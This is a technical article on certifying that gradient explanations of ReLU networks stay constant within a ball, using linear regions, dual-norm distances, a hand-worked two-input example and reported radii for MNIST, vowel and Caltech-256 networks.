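# Certified robustness of gradient explanations through the linear regions of ReLU networks

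## Gradient explanations and the linear regions of a ReLU network

A gradient explanation describes a neural network's prediction by the gradient of its output with respect to its input, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input feature. Such explanations can change drastically when the input changes imperceptibly. For networks with the ReLU activation function, however, we can compute a distance from the input within which the explanation provably stays the same. This is possible because a ReLU network is exactly linear, up to a constant, on each of many flat-sided regions of its input space.

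### The gradient as an explanation

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Softmax (or sigmoid when there are only two classes) then turns the logits into probabilities.

Explanations usually concern the logit of a single class. Sarpong and Commey (2026) follow this convention throughout *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of attribution methods, which score each input feature for its part in a prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits to probabilities when generating images typical of a class, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. In ReLU networks, the logit is also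 piecewise linear in the input, unlike the probability.

Suppose a toy model scores loan applications by the rule 3 × income − 2 × debt + 1. Its gradient is (3, −2) for every applicant. One more unit of income raises the score by 3 and one more unit of debt lowers it by 2, so in this sense income matters more. Simonyan and colleagues start from the same linear case, where a pixel's importance is the size of its weight. A deep network is not linear, so near a given image they replace it with its best linear approximation. The weights of this approximation are the gradient at that image, which one backward pass computes. They then draw a saliency map, in which the brightness of each pixel is the largest absolute value of the gradient across its colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change moves the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie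 on the object, which is plausible, but the definition does not require it.

Now let debt count only above a threshold of 1, so that the score is 3 × income − 2 × max(0, debt − 1) + 1. An applicant with a debt of 0.99 gets the gradient (3, 0), which gives debt no weight. An applicant with the same income and a debt of 1.01 gets the gradient (3, −2), although their scores differ by only 0.02.

### Early evidence that explanations are fragile

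Large networks behave like this too. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a trained network had classified correctly from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They changed the pixel values by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and compared the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after. The predicted label never changed and the confidence hardly moved. But when they moved each pixel up or down by 8 at random, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for all three explanation methods they tried, including the plain gradient. Deliberately chosen changes had a much larger effect. In a picture that the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

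The figure for random noise sounds somewhat worse than it is. An ImageNet picture has tens of thousands of pixels, so overlap in the top 1,000 is a strict measure, and Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The deliberate changes are harder to discount. As an example of what could go wrong, they describe a pathologist's image that a model labels malignant. A doctor might use the explanation to choose where to take a biopsy, but the explanation for an identical-looking image with the same label could point to a different site.

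They attribute the effect to the network's behaviour, which differs between the original image and the altered one. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both. A purely linear model could not show the effect, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, put a number on the instability. Write e(x) for the explanation at x. Their measure is the largest value of

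‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. It is zero if the explanation is constant there, and large if a nearby input has a very different explanation. They estimated it by a search with a limited budget, at most 200 evaluations per input, for seven explanation methods on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Small changes significantly affected all seven. The gradient-based methods were less unstable than LIME and SHAP, two methods that query the model on many altered copies of the input. For full-size photographs the search was so slow that they ran it on only a few images. One of these was a dog that the network labelled "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308. For a version that a person could barely tell from the original the probability was 0.7307, and the saliency map looked remarkably different.

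Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an unstable model should have a stable explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging the model may want to see every artefact that affects its output, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the features that matter consistently across a neighbourhood.

Recent measurements agree with the early ones. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) added noise to images from three collections without changing the prediction, and the maps of ordinarily trained networks degraded fastest on all three. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered inputs, made the maps steadier under noise. But it worsened another measure of stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the logits. On small pictures of clothing, this score rose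 from 11.03 to 13.12 for the plain gradient, where lower is better. Neither measure provides a bound on how far the map of a particular image can move.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU network alternates affine layers with an activation function. An affine layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. The activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, then maps each resulting number z to max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. The activation pattern of an input records whether each hidden neuron is on or off, for example as a list of 1s and 0s.

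Suppose the pattern stays fixed while the input moves. Each ReLU then multiplies its number by 1 or by 0, always the same one, and nothing nonlinear remains. For a network with one hidden layer and one output this is easy to write down. Let W and b be the weights and constants of the hidden layer, v and c those of the output, and D a diagonal matrix with the pattern's ones and zeros on its diagonal. Then

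f(x) = vᵀD(Wx + b) + c = (vᵀDW)x + (vᵀDb + c).

The gradient is WᵀDv, which does not contain x. A deeper network has one such matrix D for each hidden layer, so the product is longer, but the argument is the same.

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the plane (with d inputs, along a hyperplane of dimension d − 1). These lines cut the plane into cells. Within a cell, the first layer's pattern is fixed, so a second-layer neuron receives an affine function of the input and also switches along a straight line, if it switches there at all. The line changes angle when it enters the next cell because the affine function is different there. The proof in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) repeats this step layer by layer. Each neuron contributes one linear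 inequality, and the region is the set of points that satisfy all of them. The region is therefore a convex polyhedron, which means it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a small example with two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The first layer's three lines divide the plane into seven regions, a triangle and six unbounded regions around it. The second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed loop of six straight segments that surrounds the triangle and bends wherever it crosses one of the lines. It splits each of the six outer regions in two and leaves the triangle whole, which makes thirteen regions.

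Real networks have many more regions. A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, though most of them may belong to no input. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that before training the average number of patterns is at most about Nᵈ, where d is the input dimension, regardless of depth. Trained networks behaved similarly in their experiments. With 100 neurons and two inputs, the bound is around 10,000 patterns, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable ones. Even a small image has hundreds of inputs, which makes the bound too large to be very useful. Individual regions are simpler than these counts suggest. Gaines and Bi proved that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, a region has on average at most 2d faces, however large the network is. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, that average is at most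 1,568.

Crossing one of those faces ordinarily switches a single neuron on or off. The network's output is continuous there, but its gradient generally jumps. Because the outputs on the two sides agree all along the face, the two gradients can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the same change using lines of equal output. In a ReLU network these lines consist of straight pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient is perpendicular to the lines, so it turns abruptly at a kink. The loan model with the debt threshold has its kink at a debt of 1.

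Crossing a face does not always change the gradient. If the neuron that flips has no influence on the output, because every neuron it feeds is off, the gradient is the same on both sides. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, therefore call a maximal connected set of inputs with the same gradient a complete linear region, which can contain several linear regions. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) instead calls the sets with a single activation pattern "activation regions" and uses "linear region" for the possibly larger set. The distinction matters in practice because the distance to the nearest change of pattern can be smaller than the distance to the nearest change of gradient, but never larger.

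### Balls and certificates

To say how far an input may move, one needs a way to measure the move. Three measures are common, and each has its own "ball", the set of points within distance r of a given input. With two inputs, the balls look like this:

- The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes of the features. Its ball is a diamond, a square standing on one corner, with corners at distance r to the left, right, top and bottom.
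- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and its ball is a disc of radius r.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any one feature. Its ball is an upright square with sides of length 2r.

The diamond lies inside the disc, and the disc lies inside the square. In the loan model, income and debt can each change by up to r within the L-infinity ball, while in the L1 ball the sizes of their changes can add up to at most r. The gap between the balls widens as the number of features grows. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the corners of the L-infinity ball are a straight-line distance of 28r from the centre, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm.

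The experiments above tried many perturbations within such a ball to see whether the explanation changed. Finding a change proves that the explanation is unstable in the ball, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is stable, because the ball contains far more points than anyone can try. A limited search therefore gives only a lower bound on the instability. Tests of whether a classifier keeps its label have the same weakness. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that a stronger attack may later undermine robustness that an earlier test seemed to confirm.

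A certificate is a computed guarantee that holds for every perturbation in a stated set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built for such guarantees, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a property holds within a given radius, from certification, which finds a radius within which it holds. For the label of a ReLU network, known methods for computing an exact answer can take exponential time in the worst case, and the review cites a proof that complete verification is NP-complete.

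A constant gradient within one linear region is much easier to certify, because the region has flat sides and the distance from a point to a flat side has a simple formula. Lee and colleagues build their method on this. However, the ball cannot extend past the first side it touches, even if the gradient beyond it is almost the same. A certificate also doesn't improve the prediction or explanation it certifies. If a classifier is confidently wrong, a certificate for its label guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby, and a constant explanation can likewise be unhelpful throughout the ball.

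The method finds the linear region that contains the input, then finds the largest ball centred on the input that fits inside that region. The gradient of the logit is the same throughout the ball, so no perturbation within it can change the gradient explanation.

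## A two-input network worked by hand: the region, the ball and the constant gradient

### Finding the region

Take a ReLU network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers. The three neurons of the first layer compute

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, z₃ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.

The ReLU turns these numbers into a₁, a₂ and a₃, where aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). The two neurons of the second layer compute

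u₁ = a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − 3, u₂ = a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − 1,

and the output, which plays the part of a logit, is

f = 2 max(0, u₁) + max(0, u₂).

At the input (1, 1), the first layer gives z₁ = 2, z₂ = 2 and z₃ = −1. The first two neurons are on and the third is off, so the second layer receives 2, 2 and 0. This gives u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, so the first neuron in that layer is on and the second is off. The output is 2.

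Now let the input move, and suppose that no neuron switches. Then a₁ is simply z₁, a₂ is z₂ and a₃ is 0. Substituting these into the second layer gives

u₁ = z₁ + z₂ − 3 = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6,

u₂ = z₁ − z₂ − 1 = x₁ − 2x₂.

Since u₂ is off, the output is f = 2u₁ = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 12. The gradient explanation at (1, 1) is therefore (6, 8), and by this measure x₂ is somewhat more important than x₁.

This holds for as long as all five neurons keep their state, which amounts to five inequalities:

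- z₁ stays on if 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.
- z₂ stays on if x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 ≥ 0.
- z₃ stays off if x₁ − x₂ − 1 ≤ 0.
- u₁ stays on if 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 ≥ 0.
- u₂ stays off if x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0.

Each inequality describes a half-space, which in two dimensions is everything on one side of a straight line. The linear region of (1, 1) is the intersection of the five half-spaces.

Lee and colleagues prove the same for any number of layers. Suppose a hidden neuron has the value z and the gradient g at the input x, and let s be 1 if the neuron is on and −1 if it is off. The neuron's half-space is then the set of points x′ with

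s (z + g·(x′ − x)) ≥ 0.

The proof again goes layer by layer. If x′ satisfies the inequalities of all earlier layers, the formula for the next neuron still applies at x′, so the neuron keeps its state exactly when x′ satisfies that neuron's inequality. A point therefore satisfies all the inequalities exactly when it has the same activation pattern as x.

The order matters because the formula for a second-layer neuron is only valid while the first layer's on/off pattern stays the same. At (2, 0.1), for instance, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 equals 0.4, so u₁ would be on if the formula still held. But z₃ has switched on there, and the actual value of u₁ is −0.5. The fourth half-space therefore matches the set where u₁ is on only within the intersection of the first three. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives the same description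 in matrix form, with one half-space for each hidden neuron.

The region has only four sides. It lies above a chain of straight pieces with corners at (−0.4, 1.8), (1.2, 0.6) and (2, 1), and it extends upwards without bound. The line z₂ = 0 never touches it, because the other inequalities force z₂ to be positive. The point (100, 100) is also in the region, so the gradient there is still (6, 8).

### The distance to each side

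A ball around the input lies inside the region if it lies inside every half-space. The region radius is therefore the distance from the input to the nearest of the five lines. The redundant line z₂ = 0 does not change this distance, because a straight path from the input to that line crosses a real side first. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, observe that for any polytope, once the centre of the ball is given, it is enough to measure the distance to each plane that contains a face. Finding the best centre as well would take a linear program.

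What remains is the distance from a point to a line (or a hyperplane, with more inputs) in a given norm. Take a neuron with value z and gradient g at the input, and move the input by δ. The affine formula for the neuron then gives z + g·δ, which reaches zero when g·δ = −z. Hölder's inequality states that

|g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The Lq norm is called the dual norm of Lp. So every move that brings the neuron to zero has a length of at least |z| / ‖g‖_q, measured in the Lp norm. For each norm there is also a move that makes the two sides of Hölder's inequality equal, so this bound is the distance itself. Taking the minimum over all hidden neurons gives

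region radius in Lp = min |z| / ‖g‖_q.

Croce and colleagues prove this formula for ReLU networks. The distance formula behind it dates back at least to *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997), which uses an explicit projection of a point onto a plane in any norm to separate two sets of points.

The dual norm of the gradient of u₁ is the fastest rate at which u₁ can change per unit of distance moved in the input. Near (1, 1), this gradient is (3, 4), and u₁ has to fall by 1 to switch off.

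- In the L1 norm, the changes to the two features share one budget. It's best to spend all of it on x₂, where each unit lowers u₁ by 4. The dual norm of L1 is L-infinity, the largest absolute entry of the gradient, which is 4.
- In the L2 norm, the fastest way down is straight against the gradient, at a rate of √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit.
- In the L-infinity norm, both features can use the full budget at once, so u₁ falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit. The dual norm is L1, the sum of the absolute entries.

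The distances are therefore 1/4, 1/5 and 1/7. The same calculation for all five neurons gives the following table.

| Neuron | Value at (1, 1) | Gradient | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.894 | 0.667 |
| z₂ | 2 | (1, 3) | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.5 |
| z₃ | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| u₁ | 1 | (3, 4) | **0.25** | **0.2** | **0.143** |
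| u₂ | −1 | (1, −2) | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.333 |

The neuron u₁ is the nearest to switching in every norm, so its distance is the region radius at (1, 1), which is 0.25 in L1, 0.2 in L2 and 1/7 in L-infinity. In general, the nearest neuron can differ between norms. A neuron's value alone does not determine how close it is to switching: z₃, u₁ and u₂ all have absolute value 1, but their L2 distances range from 0.2 to 0.707. Doubling a neuron's weights and constant would double both its value and its gradient and leave the distance unchanged.

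The distance formula would divide by zero for a neuron whose gradient is zero. At the input (0, 0), for example, all three first-layer neurons are off, so u₁ stays at −3 and u₂ at −1 throughout the region, and both have zero gradient. Such a neuron cannot switch until an earlier one does, so its distance counts as infinite and the minimum is taken over the other neurons.

### Checking the certificate

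Any point strictly inside one of the three balls satisfies all five inequalities. It therefore has the same activation pattern as (1, 1), so the output there is 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 12 and the gradient is (6, 8).

Lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.9 moves the input by 0.1 in all three norms, which is within every radius. The first layer then gives 1.9, 1.7 and −0.9, and the second gives 0.6 and −0.8, so the pattern is unchanged and the gradient is still (6, 8). The output falls from 2 to 1.2, which matches the slope of 8 in x₂. Lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.7 moves the input by 0.3, which is outside every radius. The second layer then gives −0.2 and −0.4, so both of its neurons are off, the gradient is (0, 0), and the explanation no longer gives either feature any importance.

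The switch happens at x₂ = 0.75, exactly 0.25 away, at the bottom corner of the L1 ball. The L2 ball touches the same side at (0.88, 0.84) and the L-infinity ball at (6/7, 6/7). At these points u₁ is 0 and the output has a kink, so the gradient is not defined. Software must use either 0 or 1 as the slope of the ReLU there, and if it uses 0 it will return (0, 0). The guarantee is therefore best read as covering the inside of the ball but not its surface.

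Although the gradient is constant within the L2 ball, f varies between 0 and 4 there. In a classifier, a change of that size in one logit can be enough to change the label.

### Corners, and which norms are tractable

For the L1 norm, we can also find the radius without gradients, by checking the corners of the ball. Every point of the L1 ball is a weighted average of its corners, so the region, being convex, contains the whole ball if it contains the corners. The ball has two corners for each input, one with that feature increased and one with it decreased, so D inputs give 2D corners.

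There are four directions to check from (1, 1). Raising x₁ switches a neuron after a distance of 1, and lowering it switches one after 1/3. Raising x₂ never switches a neuron, and lowering it switches u₁ after 1/4. The smallest of these distances is 1/4, which agrees with the formula.

Lee and colleagues find each of these distances by binary search. They double the step until the activation pattern changes, which gives an upper limit, and then repeatedly halve the interval between a safe step, which leaves the pattern unchanged, and one that is too long. They stop when the interval is shorter than 10⁻⁷. From an initial interval of length 1 this takes 24 halvings, each requiring one run of the network and a comparison of patterns. If they report the safe end of the interval, the guarantee is valid and falls short of the true radius by less than 10⁻⁷. The search also gives a separate limit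 for each feature, which the single radius does not show. In the example, x₂ can rise without limit but can fall by only 0.25.

The same argument holds for the L-infinity ball, but it is impractical because that ball has 2ᴰ corners, one for each way of moving every feature up or down by the full amount. With two inputs that makes four corners, the same number as for L1. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the L1 ball has 1,568 corners and the L-infinity ball has about 10²³⁶. Lee and colleagues therefore call this approach intractable for L-infinity.

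The dual-norm formula avoids the problem because only one corner matters for each neuron. u₁ falls fastest when each feature moves against the sign of its entry in the gradient (3, 4), so the corner to check is the one where both features decrease. The signs of the gradient identify this corner without a search, and the sum of the absolute entries gives the rate at which u₁ falls on the way there. With N hidden neurons, there are therefore at most N corners to check, however many inputs the network has.

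The radius of the largest ball in the region has a formula for every Lp norm, which a footnote in Lee and colleagues credits to Croce and colleagues. The formula is exact apart from rounding, and L-infinity takes no more computation than L1 or L2. It also covers rarely used norms such as p = 3, where the dual exponent is q = 1.5, the corresponding norm of (3, 4) is about 5.58, and the radius is about 0.179. Most of the computation goes into obtaining the gradient of every hidden neuron, which takes some care on large networks but has to be done only once for all norms. The literature can still give the impression that only L1 and L2 are tractable. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations and defences against them by Noppel and Wressnegger, cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that the largest ball can be approximated efficiently for L1 and L2. That is a fair reading of their main text,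 which has a binary search for L1, a formula for L2 and a warning about L-infinity.

Convexity also makes it possible to get from two of the radii to all those in between. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, start from an L1 ball of radius r₁ and an L-infinity ball of radius r∞ around the same point, neither of which contains the other. A convex region that contains both balls also contains every segment between them, and so their convex hull. Croce and Hein show that the largest Lp ball in this hull has the radius

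r₁ / (r₁/r∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of r₁/r∞. In the example, r₁/r∞ is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 and α is 0.75. For p = 2 the denominator is √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25, which gives 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

This is exactly the L2 radius in the table, because the same side of the region limits both of the balls used to form the hull. If different neurons determined the two radii, the hull could give only a lower bound. The hull is still much better than converting between norms, which here would give 0.25/√2, or about 0.177. The advantage grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the L2 ball that fits in the hull can have up to about 3.8 times the radius of the one that fits in the union of the two balls. To certify a single point, one might as well apply the dual-norm formula directly. The result is more useful in training, where a method can enlarge two balls and get guarantees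 for all the norms in between.

### Exact for the pattern, a lower bound for the gradient

The radius is exact in the sense that any larger ball around the input contains points with different activation patterns. But users of gradient explanations care about the gradient, which can stay the same when the pattern changes.

At (1, 1), u₁ is the only neuron that contributes to the output, so when it switches off, the gradient drops from (6, 8) to (0, 0). The radii in the table are therefore also the exact distances to a change in the explanation.

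At (0.4, 0.6), the same network's first layer gives 0.4, 0.2 and −1.2, and the second gives −2.4 and −0.8. Both second-layer neurons are off, so the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). The nearest line belongs to z₂, at an L2 distance of 0.2/√10, or about 0.063. Crossing it switches z₂ off, but u₁ and u₂ remain off, so the gradient remains zero. The nearest place where the gradient changes is (0.8, 0.4), at a distance of about 0.447. The certified radius is therefore about a seventh of the distance over which the explanation stays constant. Lee and colleagues point out that their radius is in general only a lower bound for the complete linear region, the connected set of inputs with the same gradient.

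The complete linear region need not be convex, as Hanin and Rolnick stress when comparing the two kinds of region, so the distance to its border is harder to measure. In the example, the set where the gradient is zero has a dent at (0.8, 0.4), where a wedge with nonzero gradients cuts into it.

Equal gradients at the corners of an L1 ball do not guarantee that the gradient is constant inside it. The ball of radius 0.45 around (0.5, 0.5) has corners (0.95, 0.5), (0.05, 0.5), (0.5, 0.95) and (0.5, 0.05), and the gradient is (0, 0) at all four and at the centre. But the ball also contains (0.82, 0.4), where u₂ is on and the gradient is (1, −2). A program that compared gradients at the corners would wrongly certify this ball. The corner test is sound only if it compares activation patterns.

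The distance formula also fails, but it errs on the safe side by underestimating the distance to the border. The two lines that meet at the tip of the wedge are about 0.268 and 0.358 from (0.4, 0.6). However, the network has no kink at the nearest point on either line, because each line forms a border of the wedge only from the tip onwards. For a union of several regions, one has to measure the distance to the pieces of the border rather than to the full lines. Jordan and colleagues do this with a linear or quadratic program for each piece.

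An efficient method that always found the exact distance to the nearest change of gradient would be very surprising. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is more than one linear region, even when regions are defined by the function alone and not by activation patterns. The distance is infinite if the whole network computes one affine function and finite otherwise, so computing it exactly would also solve this NP-hard problem. Finding the distance to the nearest change of pattern, by contrast, takes only one division per neuron.

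How far the lower bound falls below the true radius of constant gradient depends on how often neighbouring patterns share a gradient. Hanin and Rolnick describe two ways this happens. The first is a coincidence between weights, which almost any small change to the weights removes. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its gradient is always 1, but both neurons switch at 0, so the region radius at x = 0.01 is only 0.01. The second is that a whole layer is off, as at (0.4, 0.6).

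Two regions whose patterns differ in one neuron can share a gradient, and this can persist when the weights change slightly. In the two-input network, the second-layer neurons are well below zero around (0.4, 0.6), so slightly different weights would leave them off and the gradient would still be zero on both sides of the line for z₂. This is a counterexample to a claim by Patel and Montúfar (2024). In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, they assume that such regions never share a gradient, and they describe this as true for all parameters outside a set of measure zero. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) is more careful and defines the agreement between the two kinds of region as a "Linear Region Assumption", which a network may or may not satisfy on a given set of inputs.

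The effect is probably smaller in large networks than in this one. Patel and Montúfar observe that a neuron influences the output if a path of active neurons leads from it to the output, and a wide network has many such paths. They suggest that neurons without such a path may contribute quite little. If so, the radius will usually be close to the exact distance for the gradient, but this needs checking for each network.

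### Inputs on a border

If the input lies on a side of its region, the region radius is 0 in every norm. At (1, 0.75), for example, u₁ is 0, and an arbitrarily small step down changes the gradient from (6, 8) to (0, 0).

A radius of 0 doesn't always mean that the explanation is unstable. At (0.5, 0.5) the neuron z₂ is exactly 0, so the formula returns 0. But both second-layer neurons are off on either side of the line z₂ = 0, and the gradient is zero throughout an L2 ball of radius 0.316.

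Croce and colleagues ignore the borders of regions because a border has a lower dimension than the region itself, so almost no input lies on one. This is reasonable for inputs with some randomness, but it fails for some others. For example, if the first layer has no bias terms, a black image coded as all zeros sets every first-layer neuron to exactly 0 and therefore lies on a border.

A neuron can also have a value of 0 without limiting the radius. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs x and y in which one second-layer neuron only passes on max(0, −y), so it is 0 wherever y is positive. Lee and colleagues state that an input compatible with several activation patterns always has radius 0, and by their definition this neuron counts as both on and off. But its gradient is also zero, so it doesn't limit how far the input can move. At x = 1 and y = 2, the remaining neurons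 give an L2 radius of 1/√2, or about 0.707. A program that computes the certificate should therefore skip neurons with zero gradient before checking their values.

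## Certificates for trained networks: MNIST digits, spoken vowels and Caltech-256 photographs

The gradients of the two-input network's five hidden neurons are easy to work out by hand, but trained networks have hundreds of neurons or more. Lee and colleagues introduced the certificate for gradient explanations and found a practical way to compute it on networks of that size. Croce and colleagues derived the same radius at about the same time, but used it to protect the predicted label. Zhang and Wu (2020) independently arrived at the same description of a region in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* and used it to study the shapes of regions.

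### How to get the gradient of every neuron

The distance formula needs each hidden neuron's value and its gradient with respect to the input. One forward pass through the network gives all the values. The gradients take more computation because back-propagation, the usual way to compute them, handles one neuron per pass. A network with 1,200 hidden neurons would need about 1,200 backward passes for each image.

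Lee and colleagues get the same gradients from forward passes alone:

1. Run the network on the input x and record the activation pattern.
2. Make a copy of the network with the same weights and constants. In place of each ReLU, the copy multiplies by a fixed number, which is 1 if the neuron was on at x and 0 if it was off.
3. Feed the copy the zero vector and note the value of every neuron.
4. Feed the copy the D unit vectors, where D is the number of inputs. The kth unit vector has a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else.
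5. For each neuron, take its value for the kth unit vector and subtract its value for the zero vector. The difference is the neuron's derivative with respect to feature k at x.

The last step is exact because the copy is affine, so moving its input by one unit changes its output by exactly its slope. The unit vectors usually lie far outside the region of x, where some of the real network's neurons would switch on or off, but the copy keeps the activation pattern of x everywhere.

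In the two-input network, the copy made at (1, 1) keeps z₁, z₂ and u₁ on and the other two neurons off. The zero vector gives z₁ = −1 and z₂ = −2. The copy passes both on unchanged, where a real ReLU would output 0, so u₁ is −1 − 2 − 3 = −6. The unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give −3 and −2. These are 3 and 4 more than −6, which matches the gradient (3, 4) in the earlier table.

All D + 1 inputs can go through the copy in one batch. Lee and colleagues compare their method with back-propagation by assuming that parallel work takes no extra time and counting each batch matrix multiplication as one operation. With M hidden layers, their method takes 2M operations. Back-propagation handles the neurons one at a time, taking 2i operations for each neuron in layer i. For four hidden layers of 300 neurons, their method takes 8 operations and back-propagation takes 6,000.

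The measured gain is smaller, a factor of about 12. A training step that required every neuron's gradient took 0.027 seconds with the forward method and 0.312 seconds with back-propagation. By a rough count, the forward method needs 400 million multiplications for one digit image and back-propagation needs 290 million, so the whole gain comes from doing the work in parallel. Software that can run many backward passes as one batch would narrow the gap.

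A third method builds up the gradients layer by layer. Collect the gradients of all neurons in layer i as the rows of a matrix Jᵢ, called the Jacobian. The first one is simply the weight matrix W₁, and each later one follows from the one before:

Jᵢ = Wᵢ Dᵢ₋₁ Jᵢ₋₁,

where Dᵢ₋₁ is the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros from the activation pattern. In the two-input network, the second layer's weights are (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). Setting the third column to zero, because z₃ is off, and multiplying by the first layer's weights gives the rows (3, 4) and (1, −2), as before. For a fully connected network this is efficient, and it is much the same calculation as feeding in the unit vectors. It suits convolutional layers badly. These slide a small filter over the image, and writing that out as an explicit matrix is expensive. The frozen copy can use the ordinary convolution code.

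For L1 radii, Lee and colleagues used their binary search, which needs no gradients but takes roughly 38,000 runs of the network per digit (about 24 halvings in each of 1,568 directions). The frozen copy needs only 785 inputs for any norm. The same gradients also give the separate limit for each feature, since the distance to a neuron's border along one axis is the neuron's value divided by its gradient's entry for that axis. The search is still simpler for finding the limit in only a few directions.

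### The radii for digits and vowels

The MNIST network had four hidden layers of 300 neurons each and classified 98% of the test images correctly. The second network identified which of nine speakers had pronounced a Japanese vowel, also with 98% accuracy. Lee and colleagues computed the radius for every test input. After ordinary training, the radii were as follows.

| Data | Norm | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Largest |
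|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | L1 | 0.0022 | 0.0053 | 0.0106 | 0.0866 |
| MNIST digits | L2 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 |
| Japanese vowels | L1 | 0.000066 | 0.000177 | 0.000337 | 0.001322 |
| Japanese vowels | L2 | 0.000023 | 0.000061 | 0.000113 | 0.000438 |

The MNIST radii refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. Stored images usually have 256 brightness levels, so the smallest change to one pixel is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The median L1 radius is about 1.4 such steps. For at least half of the test images, the explanation provably stays the same if any one pixel changes by one step. The median certificate does not cover a change of one step in each of two pixels.

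The L2 radii are even less useful. Changing one pixel by one step moves the image more than six times the median radius, and for at least three quarters of the images, the L2 ball contains no other image that can be stored with 256 levels per pixel. The largest L2 radius among the 10,000 test images allows five pixels to change by one step each. Changing all 784 pixels by one step, which nobody would notice, moves the image by 28 × 0.0039, or about 0.11, which is about 180 times the median radius. L-infinity radii are never larger than L2 radii, so they would not help.

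No two of the 10,000 test images shared a complete linear region. Lee and colleagues showed this without mapping the regions, by calculating upper and lower limits on how many the images occupied. The upper limit is the number of different activation patterns, and the lower limit is the number of different gradients, taken over all the logits together. Both were 10,000, so in this network every test image has its own linear function, and the explanation of one 7 never applies exactly to another.

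The vowel recordings have 12 channels and 7 to 29 time steps. The network is recurrent, so it reads the time steps one after another and applies the same 512 hidden neurons at each. Every application adds borders, so a 29-step recording has up to 14,848, which may partly explain why the radii are so small. The radii are not comparable with those for MNIST, though, because the vowel data are raw measurements on a different scale.

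Lee and colleagues also computed directional radii for the vowels, one upwards and one downwards for each channel at each time step. They plotted these limits as a band around the recording. The band shows how far each measurement can change on its own, but not how far several can change together.

### Sampling on Caltech-256

Caltech-256 is a collection of photographs in 256 classes. Lee and colleagues resized the photographs to 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, or 268,203 inputs per photograph, and classified them with an 18-layer residual network. They did not compute certificates for this network, a task they describe as challenging without a cluster of GPUs. The unit vectors for one photograph would take up about 290 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and their GPU had 12 gigabytes of memory.

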